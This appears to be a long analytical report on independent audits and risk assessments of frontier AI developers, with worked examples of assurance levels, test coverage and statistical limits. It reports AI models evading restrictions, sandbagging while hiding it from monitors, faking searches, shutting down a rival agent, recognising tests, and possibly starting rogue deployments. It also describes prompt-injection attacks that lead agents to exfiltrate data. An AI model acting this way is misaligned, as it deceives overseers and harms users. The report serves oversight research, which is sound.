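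ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" by August 2026. Anthropic's new report covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it called Model 2. In one controlled experiment, several Claude agents competed in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

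Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of this report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

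A simple model shows how these views fit together. For misalignment to cause a catastrophe, a model has to be misaligned, it has to be capable of causing one, and the safeguards have to fail. Let *m* be the probability of misalignment, *c* the probability that a misaligned model is capable enough, and *f* the probability that the safeguards then fail. The risk is

risk = *m* × *c* × *f*

Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 1%. If the evidence about alignment and safeguards is so weak that a reviewer thinks *m* and *f* could each be 50%, the risk is still only 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.25%. Even if both were 100%, the risk would be only 1%. The reviewer can therefore be confident that the risk is low without being confident that the model is aligned.

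But this agreement holds only while the models remain too weak. If the next model is more capable and *c* rises to 40%, the same values of *m* and *f* give a risk of 10%. Anthropic would then need much better evidence about alignment or safeguards to reach the same conclusion.

The estimate of *c* could also be wrong. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, and warns that relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. Capability is still probably the easiest of the three factors to measure, because testers can give a model thousands of difficult tasks. Misalignment is harder to test for because a misaligned model may behave well until it has an opportunity to do harm.

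#### What an alignment test can rule out

Doubts about *m* had already come up in METR's March review. The main disagreement there was over how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, meaning how likely a misaligned model would be to fail them, given that models can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and an aligned model passes the company's tests 95% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass reduces the chance of misalignment from 20% to under 3%. But if a misaligned model recognises the tests and passes 80% of the time, the chance after a pass is

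(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 17%

A company would report the same excellent result whether its model was aligned or its tests had missed the misalignment. Reviewers therefore need evidence about the tests as well as the scores. They might ask how often the tests catch models that the company has deliberately trained to misbehave. Without such evidence, a passing result is a weak reason to rule out misalignment, even if every number in the report is correct.

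#### What the withheld examples changed

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its risk report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This finding concerns *f*, the probability that safeguards fail.

In the invented example, suppose a reader of only the public report puts *f* at 10%, and the reviewers put it at 50%. With *m* at 50% and *c* at 1%, the reader would estimate the risk at 0.05% and the reviewers at 0.25%. Most people would call either figure low. For a more capable model with *c* at 40%, the estimates would be 2% and 10%. The withheld examples could therefore leave METR's verdict on the July models unchanged and still be a serious warning about later models.

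They also show why it helps to have a reviewer read the full report, even one without a login or a model to test. Redactions may remove only details that could help attackers, but those details can be the best evidence that a safeguard has failed. The public now knows what conclusion the withheld evidence supported, but not how bad the examples were or whether Anthropic has fixed the problems they revealed.

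Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR says none of its conclusions changed. The reviewers' criticisms make it unlikely that Anthropic used its veto to secure a favourable verdict in this case. But a right of veto makes published reviews harder to interpret as a group, because outsiders cannot tell whether a developer suppressed a harsher one.

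### When reviewers see more than the public

METR had far better access for its next project at Anthropic. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks there studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded in November that Anthropic's AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, measured by scores on well-specified tests, and that help from AI models explained most of the acceleration.

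Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

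Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His argument is serious, because a published method for accelerating AI research would be very useful to competitors. But Anthropic also profits from keeping the method secret, and the public can't tell how many of the redactions were necessary.

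The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement in interpreting the evidence, as well as its honesty in reporting it. Later that month, according to Mother Jones, OpenAI published richer data about its own research and found only a small increase in the pace of progress on a similar measure. The two companies may really differ, but outsiders cannot compare the underlying evidence to find out.

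In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues more broadly against relying on reviewers' verdicts. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy good safety practices, scientists outside the industry could join the debate, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators were competent.

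Anthropic partly answers this objection by breaking a general conclusion into eight claims that reviewers can examine one at a time. But a reviewer would struggle to disprove a claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit a catastrophe. Anthropic could make such claims easier to check by giving a numerical range or describing an observation that would change its assessment.

Cotra's approach also has limits, because some of the evidence would help attackers, and companies may offer less access to investigators who plan to publish nearly everything. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary or a redacted report, and giving the full report to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Someone besides the reviewers and the company's safety staff would then see all of the reasoning, but independent scientists still could not check it.

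Greater access let METR reach a more specific verdict. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. However, METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The two findings are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger is high. The second finding has more bearing on what Anthropic should do next, and readers would miss it if they were told only that METR agreed about the risk.

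### Four levels of assurance

A reader comparing METR's two reviews of the August report needs to know that one team had read a document and the other had also seen extensive internal data. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express such differences. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. At the higher levels, they make fewer assumptions and examine more of the company.

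The table's descriptions of the levels come from the proposal. The Northlake audits are invented examples of the time and methods each level might involve. The entries on what an audit can rule out are interpretations, except the one for AAL-4.

| Level | Access and scope | A possible audit of Northlake | What the audit can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best practice of early 2026, with heavy reliance on company information | For a few weeks, auditors read Heron's full risk report, question staff and repeat two tests | Clear errors in the evidence they receive |
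| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a fuller view of company-wide risk | For several months, auditors compare the company's claims with test logs and with records of how managers approved the launch | Most honest errors, and claims that the records contradict |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, and wider coverage of systems, processes and risks | Over a longer period, auditors choose which records and computers to inspect, sometimes without notice | Much deception, though perhaps not a careful and expensive effort |
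| AAL-4 | Enough access and checking to detect a company that sets out to mislead its auditors | Auditors continuously check that every large training run appears in the company's records | Deception large enough to affect the conclusions |

Brundage and colleagues think every frontier developer should begin with AAL-1, and that the few with the most advanced models should soon move to AAL-2. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 neither technically nor organisationally feasible in January 2026, and called for research and trial audits to make them feasible.

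The higher levels are much harder to reach because they require an auditor to detect deception as well as error. METR found the miscounted survey answer in May because the answer was in the material it reviewed. An auditor who suspects that a company has deleted an answer needs an independent copy of the data, and one who suspects a secret training run needs some way to account for the company's computers, because more documents from the same company would not settle either question.

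#### Where METR's work belongs

No official body assigns these levels, so any placement is approximate. METR's reviews of the 2025 pilot and of Opus 4.6 fit AAL-1 fairly well. Its reviewers saw non-public material and questioned the company, but they largely had to trust the answers. Each review also covered only one argument about particular models. The October 2026 review of the misalignment section reached AAL-1 at most, because the team used only one document.

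Of METR's projects, the November assessment of research speed comes closest to AAL-2. METR's researchers had internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff, so they depended much less on the company's written account. But they studied a single question, while AAL-2 requires a more complete view of a company's risks. An auditor could reach a strong conclusion about research speed without learning anything about how well Anthropic protects its models from theft.

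METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had a wider scope, covering AI agents inside four companies. METR (2026) believes its broader analysis and deeper access let it put limits on risk without some of the caveats its earlier projects needed. The companies could not veto the industry-wide publication, but METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, have also examined how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents, but that work again covers only part of one company's safety work.

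No public assessment seems to have received an AAL-2 rating by December 2026. The most likely candidate is the work of METR's team embedded at Anthropic, a team of six people according to Mother Jones. Their access could meet the requirement to rely less on company statements. Whether their work leads to an AAL-2 audit will also depend on which risks they examine and whether they can follow a problem into parts of the company they did not originally plan to study.

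#### What a level tells the reader

An assurance level mainly shows which assumptions the auditor has checked and which it has accepted from the company. It is not the probability that the auditor is right, so AAL-2 does not mean 80% confidence, for instance. Two AAL-2 audits could deserve different amounts of trust if one team was more skilled.

An assurance level also doesn't show an assessment's scope. The November assessment examined a narrow area in depth. The *Frontier Risk Report* covered more but was less suited to holding any one company to account. Both might fall somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2, although they are useful for different purposes. Readers would need to know both scope and level, and Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state them together.

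Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor's report state the level of assurance. An auditor may be tempted to overstate the depth of its own work, so they also propose an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Until such a body exists, an auditor that claims AAL-2 should at least list what it saw, what the company refused to show, and which conclusions depend on the company's word.

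Even a well-founded level goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. METR's October review covered Anthropic's models as of July, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 less than a month after the review appeared. METR's agreement depended mainly on the models' limited capabilities, so readers should stop relying on it when a more capable model is released.

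A high level can also accompany a bad finding. Suppose auditors spend six months inside Northlake, inspect its logs directly and discover that the filters on Heron have been off every weekend. That could be an AAL-2 audit, and its level would be a reason to take the failure seriously. Eastmere might have a favourable AAL-1 review from a team that spent three weeks reading its risk report and found no errors. If both companies advertised only their levels, Northlake would look safer despite the failure.

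## What goes unexamined inside an assessed company?

Most of a company can go unexamined even after several outside groups have assessed it. Outsiders with non-public access usually test one or two leading models for a few severe dangers, mainly help with weapons, hacking and deception. Brundage and colleagues found that these outsiders rarely see a company's internal procedures or the AI systems that only its staff use. Counts of assessed companies don't show these gaps, because they treat each company as a single unit.

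### Thirty cells for one developer

Suppose Northlake runs six systems. The public uses its Heron model through a chat product, and businesses connect to Heron through an interface with filters they can loosen. Kestrel is a coding agent that runs on Heron, and Heron Mini is a smaller, cheaper model. Northlake has trained a version of Heron for a group of hospitals. Only Northlake's own researchers can use its newest model, Osprey.

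Each system could cause harm in at least five ways, which gives a grid of 30 cells. The columns roughly follow the four kinds of risk that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover, with deliberate misuse split into weapons and hacking.

| System | Help with weapons | Help with hacking | Unintended actions | Theft of models or data | Harm to users' mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron chat product | Tested | Tested | Tested | | |
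| Heron for businesses | | | | | |
| Kestrel | | | | | |
| Heron Mini | | | | | |
| Hospital version of Heron | | | | | |
| Osprey | | | Reviewed | | |

Northlake's coverage has four correct values, depending on what is counted. Outsiders have examined four of the 30 cells (13%), two of the six systems (33%) and three of the five risks (60%). In a count of assessed companies, Northlake's coverage is 100%.

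Even 13% may overstate the coverage, since the biosecurity group that filled one of the cells had only a week and two hundred problems. Some empty cells matter less than others, though. If tests without safeguards had shown that Heron was useless to a weapon maker, the weaker Heron Mini would probably be useless too. But good results for Heron's filters would be weak evidence about Heron Mini's, which Northlake may have built differently.

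The percentage also depends on who draws the grid. Northlake could merge the chat product and the business interface into one row and raise its coverage to 4 / 25 = 16% without running any new tests. A list of the empty cells would be harder to manipulate and more useful to a customer.

Tests of real models cluster in a similar way. Two outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5, CAISI and AISI, both examined its hacking, biological and chemical capabilities and its safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). A Microsoft team covered other subjects, including psychosocial harms. Testing for the same danger twice can reveal problems the first test missed, but it does not cover dangers that no one has tested for.

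### Judging a company by its flagship

Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a conclusion about one part of a company as if it covered the whole. They describe four: judging a company by its most visible system, overlooking later changes, assuming that safe parts make a safe whole, and mistaking a secure product for a secure company.

They call judging a developer by its most visible system "portfolio blindness". Developers may also have preview versions for partners, models they have trained further for particular customers, and copies that run in a customer's own data centre. Northlake, for instance, might train the hospital version of Heron to discuss lethal drug doses frankly, because doctors need to know them. The chat product's favourable test results would still be correct, but a hospital would be wrong to rely on them.

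#### Models that only the staff use

Unexamined internal models may be the most serious gap of this kind, because they can be much more capable than anything on sale. Axios reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had such models. An unreleased research version of Claude had helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which summarises the Axios report. Axios also linked unreleased models to safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face.

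Keeping a model inside the company does not automatically make it safe, as Anthropic told Axios (quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*). Internal tools can have broader permissions than public products, and an agent working on a company's own code may be able to do more damage there than a customer's chatbot.

Pre-release tests come late for models that a company uses internally before launch. If Northlake's researchers use Osprey for six months before its launch and outside testers receive it three weeks before, nobody outside the company examines it for the first five months. If Northlake never releases Osprey, the tests may never happen.

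METR partly closed this gap with its *Frontier Risk Report*. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make such a deployment highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

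METR organised this work around companies instead of product launches and tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026. But the project examined only the risk of agents acting against their developers' intentions. For a company like Northlake, it would fill one cell in Osprey's row and leave the other four empty. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could also withdraw without public notice, so readers cannot tell from the list of participants whether another company joined and then left.

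### Changes after the assessment

A developer can change how a system behaves without changing the model, for example by editing its standing instructions, loosening a filter or connecting a new tool. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". Because of it, an assessor's accurate description of a system can be out of date a week later.

xAI's Grok chatbot shows how much one update can matter. In July 2025, shortly after an update that relaxed its safety filters, Grok produced antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. xAI temporarily suspended the chatbot's text replies. Even an excellent test of Grok from June would have been a poor guide to its behaviour that week.

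Smaller changes are harder to notice. Brundage and colleagues report that developers frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risks. Some providers switch to a weaker or compressed version of a model when their servers are overloaded, without telling the people testing it. Updates during a test have also invalidated earlier results.

Suppose Northlake changes its chat product once a week, and each change has an independent 3% chance of making the biosecurity group's findings wrong. The chance that the findings still hold after *n* weeks is

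0.97^*n*

If a test result has a 97% chance of remaining valid after each week's updates, its chance of still being valid after 26 weeks is 0.97^26, or about 45%. Real updates vary in risk, since a new colour scheme won't affect a biology result but a new search tool might affect it greatly. Still, a long series of minor updates can make a test as unreliable as one major update would.

Repeating every test after every change would be impractical. Brundage and colleagues propose checking more often the things that change faster. Auditors would examine a company's governance and culture once or twice a year, review a new training run or a serious incident when it happens, and use automated checks for settings that may change daily. A public register could also give each finding an expiry date.

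Outsiders can detect some changes to a model without the developer's help. The stampr-AI project looks for changes in the "fingerprint" of a model that customers use over the internet. Such a tool can alert assessors to a change, but they would still have to find out whether it matters. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new assessment.

### A tested model in an untested product

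Components that are safe on their own can form an unsafe system. Suppose a customer asks Kestrel to fix a software fault. Kestrel looks for help on a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to upload the customer's passwords, and it follows the instruction. Heron may have passed every test of whether it refuses harmful requests from users, and the browsing and upload tools may have worked exactly as Northlake designed them. The danger comes from combining a model that follows instructions with a source of hostile instructions and a way to send data out.

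Long tasks add to the problem. If Heron makes a harmful mistake in one of every 1,000 actions, a tester who checks single replies will seldom see one. If Kestrel takes 200 actions to finish a job, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^200 = 18%

Test results for a model can make a product that uses it look safer or more dangerous than it is. For example, a model that behaves alarmingly in tests may do little harm in a product that lets it read only three files and requires a person to approve every action.

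#### What the makers of agents disclose

Most agent products come with little public evidence about their safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent general-purpose agents as of 31 December 2025, using public documents and corrections from developers. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23. They found documented third-party tests for only three: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex.

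Only four products had a system card covering the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nine had published scores on capability tests, so some developers publish evidence of what their agents can do without publishing equivalent evidence about safety.

According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, researchers recorded eight kinds of safety information for each agent: guardrails, isolation from other software, risk evaluations, safety evaluations, third-party tests, benchmarks, rewards for reporting flaws, and known incidents. That makes 240 entries across the 30 agents.

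| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for automating business tasks | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat products with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight categories. The agents from Manus and Moonshot each had information in one.

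As with the public ratings, tests may have been run but not disclosed. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents themselves, and only four developers sent substantive comments on the draft findings. The index also excludes agents built for a single specialised field and agents that companies use only internally, so it cannot measure coverage of all AI agents. It does show that buyers of most of the 30 products it covers had little or no public evidence of an outside test.

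#### Why the model's tests do not carry over

Almost all the agents in the index run mainly on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which outsiders have tested more than most other models. This helps assessors, because a dangerous ability they find in one model may be present in many products. A company that builds on one of these models can also point to its supplier's system card. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure regulators and buyers.

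One example is Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, which works largely without supervision once a user gives it a task. Staufer and colleagues found no outside tests or safety evaluations of Comet itself. In 2025, security researchers found that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as commands, and that an attacker could use a specially written link to extract data from services connected to it. Testing the underlying model in a chat window would not have covered those connections.

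A customer could also build an agent that nobody has tested, even if the underlying model and platform have been tested. HubSpot, a business software company, offers a service called Breeze that runs on OpenAI's models. Its customers fill in templates to create agents, some of which act without a person's approval. HubSpot cannot foresee everything its customers will build, and the customers cannot inspect the model. An outside firm has tested Breeze by trying to break into it, but HubSpot has not published the firm's methods or results.

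### Secure products, exposed weights

A company can protect its product well but leave its most valuable files exposed. Northlake might require customers to log in, limit their queries and watch for abuse, while hundreds of employees can copy Heron's weights from a training server. Brundage and colleagues call it a "boundary mismatch" when an assessor examines the well-protected product and draws conclusions about the whole company.

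A thief who had the weights could run Heron without Northlake's filters and train it to stop refusing. The safeguard tests of the chat product show what an ordinary user can get, but they don't apply to someone with a stolen copy. Only the tests without safeguards would still help estimate what the thief could do. An empty cell in the theft column therefore weakens the safeguard results beside it.

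Thieves have taken secrets about AI research from at least two frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues, who think there have probably been other thefts that are not public. To judge this risk, an assessor has to examine where the company stores its weights, which employees can access them and who controls the computers. That requires far more cooperation from the company than testing a chatbot does, and the company has good reason to limit how many outsiders learn these details.

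### Safety culture

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment that explicitly examined the safety culture of a frontier developer. Safety culture here means how people behave when safety conflicts with a deadline or a sales target. It includes whether a junior engineer will report a bad result and whether managers will listen.

Brundage and colleagues use the aircraft maker Boeing to show why it matters what an assessment leaves unexamined. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the American aviation regulator's interests when they checked the company's work. In internal surveys, 39% of staff reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing had procedures for certifying its aircraft, but reading them alone would not have revealed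 the pressure on staff.

The documents that AI companies publish may not show how the companies work in practice. A whistleblowing policy, for example, shows that employees have a way to report a problem, but not whether they dare to use it. Auditors could learn more from confidential surveys and interviews, and from checking what happened after employees objected to earlier launches.

Several employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that they feared their executives would put commercial interests ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had added safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a commercial cost. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people, but people who talk to reporters may be unusually worried. An assessor able to survey a random sample of employees could estimate how common the concern is.

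### Effects on society

The usual safety tests also leave out many of AI's effects on society, such as bias and pollution. Developers and outsiders both publish on these subjects, but very unevenly. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them written entirely by outsiders.

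The study scored each source from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who prepare data or moderate content. A source scored 0 if it didn't mention the subject, 1 if it mentioned it vaguely, 2 if it gave concrete results with little explanation, and 3 if it gave enough detail to understand the results properly. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Release reports alone average about 0.56 in the study's quarterly figures, so the 0.77 probably includes what developers published later.

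The gap partly reflects how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside work by subject and kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. But they scored developers' release reports on all seven subjects, including those the reports never mentioned. If Northlake described its bias tests in full and ignored everything else, its report would average 3 / 7 = 0.43, while an academic paper with the same tests could score 3. The results show that outsiders explain in detail the subjects they choose to study, but not that they have examined all seven subjects for every model.

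#### Less about bias and the environment

Developers disclose less about bias and environmental impact than they did a few years ago. The yearly scores in this table combine the study's quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models.

| Year of release | Models | Environmental costs (0–3) | Bias and stereotypes (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
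| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 |

Part of the decline could come from new developers that never disclosed much, but the researchers also found that the same companies gave less detail over successive models. For example, Meta reported fully on bias for its OPT model and the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent model in the study. The trend for bias may not last, since the average rose to 1.09 for the 11 models released in the third quarter of 2025.

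Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models to find out why some topics go unreported. One said that companies avoid reporting on the environment because it "has become a touchy subject". Another said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate. Ten people cannot represent the industry, but their answers fit the environmental figures. Developers published environmental information in 2022, so a lack of methods is unlikely to explain why they later stopped.

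Developers' reported results on shared tests have a similar gap. Almost all leading developers publish scores on common tests of capability, but when Stanford HAI checked seven leading models for scores on nine tests of safety and responsible AI, only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two. The companies run other tests internally, but outsiders cannot use those to compare models.

#### What only the developer knows

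Outsiders can measure Heron's bias by asking it ten thousand questions, but they can't learn this way how much electricity Northlake used to train it, where the training data came from or what the people who labelled the data earned. Reuel and colleagues found that only 15 of the 186 release reports (8%) included any information about this labour, and outsiders had published almost nothing on it either.

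Sometimes the developer itself lacks some of the information. The emissions from training depend partly on where the data centre gets its electricity, and one interviewee said that some companies that rent out computers will not disclose even the data centre's postcode. Better access to the model would not reveal facts like these, so an assessor needs records from the developer and sometimes from its suppliers.

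Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail a source gave, not whether its methods were sound. A developer could earn a 3 for fully describing a bias test that considers only men and women, but a 1 for a much better test mentioned in one vague sentence. The researchers left the quality of the tests for later work, because nobody can judge a test without knowing how the developer carried it out.

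## Why can a favourable assessment be wrong?

A favourable assessment can be wrong even when unbiased assessors examine the right system and accurately report what they see. Most favourable results mean only that testers looked for a failure and did not find one. The strength of this evidence depends on how many tests they ran, how closely the tests resembled real use, and whether the testers could have detected the failure if it was there.

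### What 300 clean tests can rule out

Suppose testers send Northlake's Heron model 300 harmful requests, drawn at random from those that users will make, and it refuses them all. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of this clean result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that Heron fails at most about 1% of the time, but they cannot rule out any lower rate. For *n* clean tests, the upper bound is the failure rate *p* that solves

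(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

If users send Heron ten million such requests, a failure rate of 1% means 100,000 failures. The testers' result is also consistent with Heron never failing. To lower the bound to 100 failures in ten million uses, the testers would need 300,000 tests without a failure. A bound of 1% may be good enough for rude replies, but it is far too high for help with a nerve agent.

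Some real tests are much larger. Apollo Research's test of GPT-6 Astra for falsified data included 20,000 control runs in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. According to OpenAI, Astra produced no false labels in these runs. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.015%, which could still mean 1,500 failures in ten million runs, and it applies only to that task with those instructions.

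Even a very large sample will probably miss very rare failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear among a million simulated ones. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

The rule also holds only if the tests are independent and the testers notice every failure. If the 300 requests are really 30 requests with ten wordings each, and Heron responds the same way to all ten, the testers have only 30 independent results and the bound rises to about 10%. If the marking software misses half the failures, the original bound doubles to 2%.

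### When tests do not resemble real use

Testers rarely draw their requests at random from real use. They deliberately pick difficult or suspicious cases, which helps them find faults but makes it hard to estimate how often users will meet them. Without a random sample, the 3/*n* bound applies only to requests like the ones in the test.

OpenAI's tests of whether Astra respects restrictions produced very different results depending on where the restriction came from. In one test, Astra never tried to get around a second AI model's decision to block an action as unsafe. In another, Astra tried to get around warnings from its working environment, such as error messages denying access, in 19% of runs. The first result alone would have suggested that Astra always respects restrictions. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI expanded its system card to stress that the absence of failures in its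 tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

Replaying past conversations can bring a test closer to real use. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They then compared these replies with what happened after the model's release. In 13 cases, the frequency of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. A standard set of prompts that earlier models had handled badly predicted the direction correctly in only seven, about as many as expected by chance.

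Predictions from replayed conversations can also be badly wrong. Some GPT-5 models used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had performed a search. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 turns of conversation, but the actual rate was 35.2. They mainly blame differences between the replay software and the real product, so even small differences can make a test built on real conversations inaccurate.

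### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

In a test for a dangerous ability, a low score is the favourable result, but a model can score low because the testers used it badly. Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation, and it depends on the instructions, the tools and the software that connects the model to the task.

The software around a model can greatly change its score, even when the model stays the same. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter specific to its provider and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard setup, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Critics treat the higher score as inflated, which is a fair objection when judging whether Astra has general intelligence. An assessor of danger should worry more that the lower score understates what the model can do, because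 a determined attacker can also build better software around it.

Refusals cause a similar problem. Suppose Heron answers 50 of 100 questions about dangerous biology correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20. Its score is 50% if refusals count as failures, 62.5% if testers leave them out and 70% if refusals count as successes. OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as successes to obtain a cautious upper limit, as quoted in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*. The post suggests that this adjustment may have produced the few large improvements in Astra's results. A cautious method can therefore exaggerate progress, though when testing whether a model is dangerous, overestimating its abilities is safer than underestimating them.

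Good elicitation takes time, which testers often lack. NPR reports that SecureBio got four business days with Astra instead of the agreed five and reduced the scope of its work. A model could also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, the model could hide this from monitors designed to catch it. This shows what Astra can do when instructed, but is much weaker evidence that it underperforms on its own.

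### Familiar questions and misleading scores

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data, since the model may remember them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI then worried about contamination and built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test. So memory cannot explain all of Astra's apparent skill.

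Contamination makes a model look more capable, which overstates the risk in a test for dangerous skills. In a test of safeguards it understates the risk, because a model trained on particular harmful requests may refuse those but answer similar ones. If 200 of Heron's 300 requests had appeared in its training, only the other 100 would be good evidence of how it handles new requests, and the upper bound would be 3%. In one set of tests on Astra, OpenAI partly guarded against this by generating half of the prompts with an attacking model that it had not used for training.

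A benchmark with entirely new questions may still measure the wrong thing. HealthBench, for example, scores medical answers against a list of criteria, and longer answers have more chances to satisfy them. GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and Astra 56.9, but after OpenAI adjusted for length, Astra scored 58.3 and GPT-5.5 56.5. A customer who chose a model by the raw score would have been choosing it at least partly for its longer answers.

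Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect two kinds of validity. Construct validity means that a test measures the property it is meant to measure, and ecological validity means that the result holds in realistic conditions. HealthBench tends to give long answers higher scores, which is a problem of construct validity. Even if that were corrected, a model could answer the test's questions very well and still do badly with a frightened patient who leaves out the most important symptom.

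### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores mean that developers are losing ground. That is possible, but the scores alone are not enough to tell.

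Evidence of test awareness usually comes from a model's written reasoning, which may leave a lot out. Williams and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each record came from a test or real use. They also counted how often the original reasoning mentioned an alignment test and how often it discussed grading or oversight more generally.

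| What GPT-5.2 was working on | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning discussed grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
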